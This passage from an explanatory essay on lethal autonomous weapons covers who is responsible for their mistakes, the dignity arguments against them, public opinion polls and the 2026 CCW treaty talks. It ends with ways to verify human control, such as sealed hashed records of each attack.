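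Simpson and Müller suggest a standard for those mistakes. Engineers design a bridge for certain loads and weather, because making it strong enough for every conceivable flood would waste money. If rain expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone having done wrong. Under their standard, an autonomous weapon may likewise kill some civilians without anyone being to blame, if it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the remaining risk is as low as the technology allows.

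Mud is far more common in war than a once-in-300-years event, so by this standard the people who designed the ambulance tests did a poor job, and the officials who approved the drone without noticing the omission share the blame. The first condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because an army may carry out more strikes when drones are cheap. If drones make half as many mistakes per strike as soldiers, but the army carries out three times as many strikes, wrongful deaths rise by half.

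Susanne Burri, another philosopher, rejects the idea that a targeting decision is morally flawed just because a machine made it. If Burri is right, we should ask whether the people who built and used a drone took enough care, as we would with any other dangerous machine. In the ambulance case, the commander took enough care but the testers didn't. The testers are then responsible, so there is no responsibility gap, though this is awkward for the law, which has far more rules for commanders than for testers.

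### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for the harm, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

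One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. A pilot then raised the nose so far that the wings lost lift. The stall warning went silent when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept, and sounded again when the nose came down, even though lowering the nose was the right thing to do. The crew made serious errors, but the design made those errors harder to correct.

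The legal result was clearer after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, who had apparently been watching a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person's constant attention during hours when almost nothing happened.

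An army could easily create the same arrangement. After the ambulance attack, it could require an operator to approve each target for 20 drones. If each drone proposes one target a minute, the operator has three seconds per target. If a drone then hits another ambulance, investigators will find that a person approved the strike. The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust their software, and the officers who used old records to approve the strike on the school at Minab may have been in a similar position.

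However, armed forces don't always make a scapegoat of the person nearest the weapon. They may protect their own people instead, which is no better for the victims. Crootof notes that nobody on the Vincennes or elsewhere in the US Navy was publicly punished for shooting down Flight 655, even though the crew had misread correct data.

### Proposed remedies

The main proposals would produce different results in the two versions of the ambulance case.

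| Proposal | The commander reasonably trusted the drone | The commander knew of the 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| War torts (the state pays without proof of fault) | The state pays | The state pays |
| Recklessness offence | Nobody is convicted | The commander may be convicted |
| Decision logs | Investigators can see that the tests left out mud | Investigators can prove what the commander knew |
| Named responsible officer | An officer may lose a command or a career | The officer may also face prosecution |

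Crootof's proposal for war torts would do the most for victims. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed strict liability for serious violations by autonomous weapons, which means the state would pay even if nobody was careless, as the owner of a dangerous animal often must. Victims can rarely prove what went wrong inside a weapon, while the state chooses the design and can afford to pay. Strict liability would also make states consider how often they use a dangerous weapon, as well as how carefully.

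Crootof thinks states might accept this because it separates payment from guilt. The United States refused to admit fault for Flight 655 but offered the families money soon afterwards. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But governments usually prefer to decide for themselves when to pay. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

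The amount of compensation matters as well, because low payments under war torts could make it cheaper for a state to pay for mistakes than to prevent them. Suppose better tests would cost $1 million a year and prevent eight wrongful deaths. After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the tests would save $48,000 in compensation, so a government that cared only about money wouldn't run them. At $300,000 a death, they would save $2.4 million, more than they cost.

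A clear recklessness offence would cover commanders who know a weapon is unreliable and use it anyway. Crootof is wary of making negligence a war crime too. That caution seems right for a commander who relied on 3,000 successful tests, but it leaves the careless tester to the disciplinary system, which depends on an army's willingness to investigate itself.

The other proposals work poorly without decision logs, though the logs themselves don't make anyone liable. A useful log would record the software version, the search area, the test results the commander saw, and what the drone detected before it fired. An attack drone may destroy its own computer on impact, so the army should store as much as possible at the launch site and transmit the rest when the link allows. Someone outside the unit also needs access to the logs. The Senate committee's bill would take a modest step toward this by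 requiring incident reports to Congress.

A named officer could accept responsibility before a weapon enters service. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept it. Sparrow objects that it would be unfair to punish officers for actions they could not control. Agreeing in advance makes the punishment less unfair, but it doesn't create the intent that Article 30 requires, so the penalty would usually have to be dismissal or demotion rather than prison.

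Naming an officer to answer for a drone's unlawful killings helps only if that officer is senior enough to prevent them. A lieutenant who launches the drone would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he or she barely controls. A general who can demand more tests, restrict where the drone flies or refuse to accept it has a fair chance of preventing the deaths, and being answerable for them gives the general a personal reason to ask whether anyone has tested the software on hard cases such as a muddy ambulance.

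## Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill, even lawfully and accurately?

Suppose an autonomous weapon obeys the law of war and makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and a general has agreed to answer for any unlawful deaths. Many people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Their objection applies to the killing of enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Better software can't answer their objection, because it isn't about mistakes.

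### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, set out the objection in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Even if autonomous weapons saved lives overall, he wrote, we would have to ask whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If it is, no level of technical competence could justify them. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

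1. Killing is so serious that a person must decide to do it and accept responsibility for each life lost.
2. A machine can't do that, because it has no morality and no life of its own to lose.
3. So letting a machine decide treats its targets as less than human, which Heyns compared to using "some kind of mechanized pesticide".

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that people and states have a legal duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, and that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgment. Heyns was more cautious and called for a moratorium until states had agreed on rules.

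Letting a machine decide to kill would remove mercy, among other things. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, so a lawful and accurate weapon would have fired. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the minimum standard for soldiers would never rise above it, as people sometimes do.

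That would be a real loss, but soldiers also fall below the minimum, and their victims count too. An army could also program a weapon to spare anyone who is unarmed and running away. That wouldn't be mercy, but the man in the trench would probably care more about surviving than about the reason he was spared.

### Artillery, mines and hurried approvals

Artillery crews kill people they never see, and nobody considers whether to spare each of them. If dignity requires a decision about every individual, most of modern warfare violates it. If it requires only that a person somewhere decide to start the attack, as Heyns puts it at one point, a commander who launches an autonomous drone may meet that requirement.

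A more plausible middle position is that the wrong lies in killing people about whom nobody has made any judgment. An artillery commander usually attacks particular people for a reason, such as that they are firing from a wood. A commander who sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for nine hours may know nothing about the people it will kill. A short search of a small area might then be no worse than firing a shell, while leaving a mine in the ground for years would be worse than either.

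Heyns thought landmines were banned partly out of concern about machines holding power over life and death, but the main reason was that mines went on maiming civilians long after wars ended. The 1997 treaty bans only mines designed to be set off by people. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, which kill crews just as mechanically. Sharkey (2018) concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons shouldn't rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise it.

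The argument also covers more than many of its supporters intend. B., the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name that Lavender proposed, was making decisions but hardly weighing the value of a life. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. B.'s account suggests that this can also happen when a person approves each target. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should therefore object to rubber-stamped approvals too.

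### Respect for enemies

Sparrow, who had earlier based his case on the responsibility gap, made a different argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, and that whatever we do to him must be directed at him as a person. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have that relationship with the person who dies.

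Sparrow himself points out a weakness in this argument. A robot may be just a tool, in which case the relationship would be between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know who is there either, and nobody knows in advance who will step on a mine.

So Sparrow appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on what people in a society think, and Sparrow argues that most people already think sending a robot to kill someone is deeply disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but he thinks it is still enough to justify a ban.

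The comparison with corpses identifies something that a count of deaths leaves out, but shared revulsion can be a poor guide to what is wrong. In 1139 a church council condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, and few people now think an arrow insults its target more than a sword does. If the public gets used to autonomous weapons, Sparrow's argument will also lose most of its force, even though the weapons will be doing what they did before.

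### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) look for an objection that doesn't depend on opinion. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most of us would still think something is wrong with his killings, and with an army that deliberately recruited such men. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules but feels nothing about the people he kills. They argue that a machine has a similar defect, since it can't act for moral reasons.

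One can reply that a rifle has no reasons either, and that only the commander's reasons matter. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, as a rifle or an ordinary mine does not. Oddly, this means that a mine that could recognise and spare civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to a mine that kills whoever steps on it.

They accept this because they think their objection can be outweighed. The mine that spares civilians would be better overall. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might be acceptable. Their argument gives an army a reason to prefer human decisions when the results are similar, but it doesn't rule out the weapon imagined here.

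### The civilian who wants the more accurate weapon

Imagine an army is about to attack an enemy unit in a village. Infantry would probably kill ten villagers by mistake, and autonomous drones would kill six. The villagers have an obvious reason to prefer the drones. The historian Brian Williams similarly argued that residents of Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army.

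Sparrow considers this irrelevant, because the villagers never agreed to be in danger, and someone who must choose between two threats hasn't consented to either. He also rejects the comparison with soldiers, since an army can't excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians by pointing out that others would have killed three.

The villagers' preference doesn't justify the attack, as he says, but if the attack will happen anyway, it is a strong reason to use the less deadly method, just as it would be in a choice between two kinds of bomb. His point about negligence is also less decisive than it looks, because some mistakes happen despite every reasonable precaution, and the weapon imagined here makes fewer mistakes. It is hard to see how respect for the enemy soldiers could justify the deaths of four more villagers.

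But the choice is rarely that stark. If a person using the same cameras and software could approve each target, and six villagers would still die, the army could respect the dignity objection without more civilians dying. Heyns himself accepted that if robots complied with the law better than the alternatives, armies might have a duty to use them.

### Sparing soldiers, and starting wars

Bradley Strawser, one of the three philosophers who wrote about acting for the right reasons, is better known for an argument on the other side. In 2010 he defended a "principle of unnecessary risk": if you order someone to pursue a good aim, you shouldn't expose them to deadly danger when a safer method would work as well. He used it to argue that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft where they can. He and his co-authors later wrote that a similar argument supports fully autonomous weapons.

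The principle is hard to dispute in ordinary cases, such as sending a robot to defuse a bomb. But it applies only if the safer method isn't unjust and doesn't make the world worse. Opponents argue that autonomous weapons fail these conditions, so the principle can't refute them. As with Arkin's point about self-preservation, remote control usually works just as well, so the principle favours autonomy mainly where radio links fail and the alternative is to send troops.

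Heyns replied that lower risk may make wars easier to start. Leaders hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will object. Supporters of robots compare using them with launching a ground invasion, but if the public wouldn't accept an invasion, the alternative may be no war at all. Heyns added that an enemy who can't reach the other side's soldiers may attack its civilians instead.

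Fewer deaths in each war could therefore mean more deaths overall. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by a quarter, the total would rise once wars became more than a third more frequent (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). Nobody knows whether they would have an effect of that size. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and its governments were very reluctant to send ground troops, so the low risk probably did make that war easier to start. But many people think NATO was right to fight it, to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. NATO also used human pilots, which illustrates Sparrow's point that the worry applies to any weapon that keeps its user safe and gives little reason to single out autonomous ones.

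### The Martens clause

If these arguments don't settle the question, public opinion might still have legal weight. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague couldn't agree on every rule for land warfare, so the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed a clause to cover the gaps. Under the modern version, in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants remain protected in cases that treaties don't cover by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

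Heyns reads the Martens Clause as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience. Courts have been more careful, and the judges in the Kupreškić case wrote that the clause does not make humanity and public conscience independent sources of law, but that courts should consult them when a rule is imprecise. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Although these weapons have horrified people for decades, the court couldn't decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

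Public revulsion alone probably can't make a weapon illegal, but it could help settle an unclear point of law, such as how much human judgment the duty to take precautions requires. Even then, a court would have to decide whether an opinion poll measures public conscience.

Two political scientists argued about this in 2016. Charli Carpenter had found in a 2013 survey that most Americans, including most of the military personnel who took part, opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm such opposition was. Support rose among people who were told, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he later told students that information about what others were doing also increased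 support. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the clause.

Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that prompting people to think about costs and benefits doesn't reveal their conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had measured how context changes attitudes, not conscience itself. He acknowledged that his participants were a convenience sample, not a representative one, and that he hadn't tested a description in which autonomous weapons were worse than other weapons.

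Carpenter is partly right, because people may approve of something useful while still thinking it wrong. But if people drop a conviction as soon as someone mentions an advantage, that conviction is weak evidence of conscience. Horowitz's results suggest that a single poll shouldn't be quoted as showing what humanity thinks.

### What the polls found

The most quoted polls are by the polling company Ipsos for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. Ipsos told people that the weapons, unlike existing drones, would select and attack targets "without human intervention", and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), 61% of 18,795 adults were opposed and 22% in favour. In *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 28 countries, the figures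 were 61% and 21%. Both polls were online, and in ten of the 26 countries in the 2019 poll, including China, India and Russia, the participants were richer and better connected than the population.

In the earlier poll, two thirds of opponents, or about 40% of everyone asked, said the weapons would cross a moral line "because machines should not be allowed to kill". The other opponents gave only other reasons or none, and reasons such as technical failure (cited by 45% of opponents) wouldn't apply to the reliable weapon imagined here. So the polls show that a majority opposes autonomous weapons, but not that a majority thinks machines must never kill.

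Later research also finds a mixture of motives. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found in two American surveys that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support in similar ways in all four countries, but that describing the enemy as a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

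Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. One statement was that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Ipsos also asked how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield "without human intervention". The table gives the averages for the seven countries that were also in the 2018 poll.

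| Country | Opposed autonomous weapons, 2018 | Machines should never decide, 2026 | Autonomous defence system is appropriate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 72% | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Spain | 65% | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 60% | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| France | 59% | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 58% | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Britain | 54% | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| United States | 52% | 6.05 | 4.31 |

People strongly endorsed the principle and then, on average, mildly accepted a weapon that seems to break it. They may have made an exception for defence, or pictured "enemy units" as vehicles with nobody inside. Spain was also among the most opposed countries in 2018 and among the most accepting in 2026, while Britain went the other way. Opinions may have shifted in seven years, but the difference in wording probably matters too.

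In every country, the autonomous system was still the least popular of the six military uses of AI in the survey. Opposition in principle predicted lower support for it, but people's views on whether AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly. Many people had no view. In France, about a third didn't rate the autonomous system, while a tenth didn't rate the statement that machines should never decide. Those people could still be persuaded either way. All but the last three days of interviews took place before the war on Iran and the strike on the school at Minab.

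## Can states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

After more than ten years of talks, states have listed points that an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain, but they have not reached one. They hold the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 members limit particular weapons by adding protocols to it. In November 2026 the members gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Even if it is binding, outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a person approved an attack.

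### What the November conference decided

CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their most recent protocol, agreed in 2003, covers unexploded and abandoned munitions.

Before the conference, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed that states meet for 15 days each year and negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The protocol would bind the states that accepted it. But on the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

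*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was then weakened. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. The final text calls for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

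The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to the legal news site Jurist.

Under the old mandate, quoted in United Nations (2025), the experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument". They must now write the instrument itself, so Switzerland is right that something has changed. But the change is small, because a government that did not want rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028, or accept the text only if it stays voluntary.

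The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, correctly expected states to miss that deadline.

Panama has pointed to another route, Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a special conference on a new protocol. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 70 members favoured negotiations in September, and a majority of the 128 members is 65. So supporters may already have enough votes to call the conference. They would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol there, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention, which was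 by consensus.

### What the draft says

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, one prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and one regulating the rest. The experts agreed on elements of both in September 2026. The table compares what they agreed with what they removed or left open. It draws on Human Rights Watch and on statements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

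| Part of the text | What the experts agreed | What they removed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A description of lethal autonomous weapons for use within the CCW | Refinements for later negotiations |
| Prohibitions | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law | A clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit |
| The human role | Control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly, to keep attacks lawful | Practical guidance on how to exercise them, and any mention of ethics |
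| Reducing risk | Precautions at several stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects | Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, and legal reviews of modified weapons |
| Accountability | Measures to keep people responsible | How states would put them into practice |

The definition matters most, because no other rule applies to a weapon that falls outside it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from December of that year, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An earlier version used only "select and engage", as American policy does, and the experts argued at length over "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

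The extra word could exclude many weapons from the rules. For example, when a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation and the tanks scatter into the trees, the drones choose which tanks to hit. But a government that wanted a narrow treaty could argue that its reconnaissance staff had already identified the tanks, so the drones did not do all three things and the rules do not apply.

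The clause on the human role is also loose. The American, Brazilian and Singaporean delegates described it as requiring "control and human judgment", a word order that doesn't make it obvious that the control must be human. The word "indirectly" suggests that a commander could satisfy the clause by setting limits before launch and then no longer supervising the weapon, even if it is a drone that hunts people in a town.

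The first tier would prohibit that drone only if it cannot comply with the law, and lawyers disagree about whether it can. The Red Cross's proposal avoids this dispute by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. As it stands, the first tier mostly repeats existing law, so any real change would have to come from the second tier.

The cuts have weakened the second tier. Without traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a weapon detected and why it fired, investigators of an unlawful attack would have little to work with. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The elements are not binding.

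### Who wants a treaty, and who doesn't

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that people should control these weapons, but said each state should decide how. A rule on those terms would let each government define human control for itself and judge its own compliance.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. It praised the September text and asked for a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups on law and technology, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The subject is complicated enough to justify all three requests, but a government that only wanted to delay would make the same ones.

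China says it supports developing rules within the CCW, provided everyone agrees. Its definition, which it put forward in 2018 and largely repeated in 2022, explains how it can favour a ban while building drone swarms. A weapon falls under it only if it has five features:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it after launch.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
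- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Few armies would want such a weapon, and using it would almost certainly already be unlawful. The Russian drone that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would probably fall outside the definition. Although apparently nobody could have called it back, it looked for particular kinds of target, and Ukrainian experts reported no sign that it learned in flight.

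India wants more time for discussion and told the meeting that rules should not stigmatise new technologies or hold back legitimate research. Israel has long argued that existing law is enough, and in October it voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states abstained on an earlier resolution in 2024. Ukraine has an obvious reason for caution because it depends on drones.

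The number of states that support a legally binding instrument depends on how support is defined. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, puts it at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is a weaker claim. Support has grown, though. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, and a year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations.

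The largest majority came on 29 October 2026 in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. States could vote yes more easily because the word "instrument" covers voluntary guidelines as well as treaties. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding either.

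The number of states in favour has hardly changed since 2023, when 164 supported the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but has voted against them since 2025.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW. The main objection, made by Singapore's delegate, is that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but also warned against moving them out of the CCW. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that supporters will now have to move them. They have to choose between weak rules that Russia and America might accept and stronger rules that both would almost certainly reject.

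### Promises between Washington and Beijing

Two governments can agree on a limit without waiting for 126 others. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but neither defined "control" or offered a way to check that the commitment was being kept. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022.

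President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

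Bessent's version would cover every military decision, far more than the 2024 statement does, but it is much weaker. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies each target or one who switched the system on last week. And if the two sides remember the conversation differently, they have no written text to check.

The nuclear promise is more credible than its lack of detail suggests, because the risk of a false alarm gives each side a reason to keep people in charge whatever the other does. But like the Senate committee's nuclear clause, it does not cover AI systems that only give advice.

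A practical arrangement may do more good than a broader promise. After an earlier summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), an Axios report. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to ram an American one, Chinese officials could use the channel to say so before the United States retaliated. American officials might not believe them, but they would have an alternative explanation to check.

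### Checking a limit that exists only in software

Arms control usually works by counting physical objects. American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases to check how many warheads a missile carried. Missiles also take up space, need crews and are hard to build in secret.

Inspectors can't check a limit on autonomy by counting. If a drone is built to show an operator each vehicle it finds and wait for approval, a programmer can remove the wait by changing a few lines of code, or the manufacturer can provide a setting that does the same. The drone looks the same after the change, so an inspector who sees it ask for approval one day learns little about whether it will ask the next.

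Inspectors could read the code, but armed forces would be reluctant to let them, since an enemy that knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its own. Turkey, a major exporter of drones, said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Inspectors might instead check that a weapon still carries the software they approved, without reading it. That would work for a system that rarely changes, but drone makers in Ukraine update their software constantly. A second computer hidden in the drone would also defeat the check.

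Outside observers also can't reliably tell whether a drone is autonomous. A drone that transmits nothing may be autonomous, as Ukrainian experts concluded about the one in Zaporizhzhia, but it may also be on terminal guidance or trailing a fibre-optic cable. Silence suggests autonomy when a drone has flown a long way without a cable and then picks out a moving vehicle, but it is very weak evidence in the last kilometre of flight.

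### Sealed records of each attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Instead of proving what a weapon could do, a state would keep evidence of what its people did in each attack. The steps might look like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered, and when.
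2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. Anyone who later changes a single frame of the video will get a different code.
3. The army sends the code to an international body and keeps the record secret.
4. If someone complains about an attack, the body asks for that record and computes the code again. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record.

The army reveals almost nothing unless someone asks for a record. Each code is 32 bytes, so the codes for 10,000 attacks would take up 320 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The method also works when jamming cuts the drone's link, because the operator chooses the target before the link is lost, so the control station already has the evidence.

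Inspectors could find violations by checking a small random sample of records. Suppose 2% of an army's records show that no person chose the target. If inspectors open 150 records at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one of these.

A cheating army would not deposit records of those attacks. The victims' side would then have to supply the time, the place and preferably some wreckage, and ask for the matching code. If there was none, the army would have to explain why or deny that the drone was its own.

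A matching code also can't show that the record was honest. An army could let the drone choose the target and have somebody press a button just to record human approval. The times in the record would help expose this, because an operator who approves a target every three seconds is plainly not examining them. Sealed records could therefore reveal more about human control than a treaty that merely required human approval, and they would have been useful in judging B.'s account of Lavender.

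Governments would find it hardest to accept this system in wartime, when it matters most. Russia and Ukraine, for example, would have to trust a body in Geneva or New York with evidence about their current operations. They could agree to open their records after a year or two, which would protect military secrets but let a violator keep breaking the limits until then.

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to police than rules about software. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to avoid dangerous manoeuvres close by. Crews could see violations, and the two navies met every year to discuss them. States could agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships, and they could check this by radar without knowing what software the drones run. Such a rule wouldn't protect a civilian on a road in Ukraine, but it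 would address the danger that two automated forces start shooting at each other.

### Blinding lasers

States can sometimes keep a limit that nobody verifies. In October 1995 the CCW adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors. The United States had been working on lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale that year. Yet no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

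Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons like the precedent of the protocol banning blinding lasers because states acted before the weapon spread. But states gave up little by agreeing to it. Armies have plenty of other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and the weapon could be used to blind their own soldiers too. The protocol also still allows the lasers armies use most. They may use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people, and they don't violate the protocol if one of these uses blinds someone by accident.

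Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers and have already spread, so states would give up much more by banning them altogether than they did by banning the lasers. The laser ban is a better precedent for a few narrow limits. Armies would lose little by promising never to build a weapon that nobody can switch off and never to let a machine start a nuclear war.

### Landmines on Russia's borders

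After members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only on weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada and other governments negotiated a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, the 1997 landmine treaty. More than 160 states have joined and have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. This partly answers Singapore's objection, because it shows that a treaty can achieve a lot without the great powers.

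The landmine treaty is only a partial guide to what a treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve, because many of the states that joined it had mines to destroy or clear. A treaty on autonomous weapons would remove few weapons if it attracted mainly countries that don't build them. It might still influence companies, exports and allies, and make an American or Russian general consider how a strike will look.

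In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Finland, which has about 1,340 km of border with Russia, had destroyed its stockpile after joining. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not release a state during a war. It instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

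These governments had kept their promise for years and gave it up when they thought keeping it might make them lose territory. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the danger did not make withdrawal inevitable. Norway may have needed mines less because its border with Russia is only about 200 km long, but its government also argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines.

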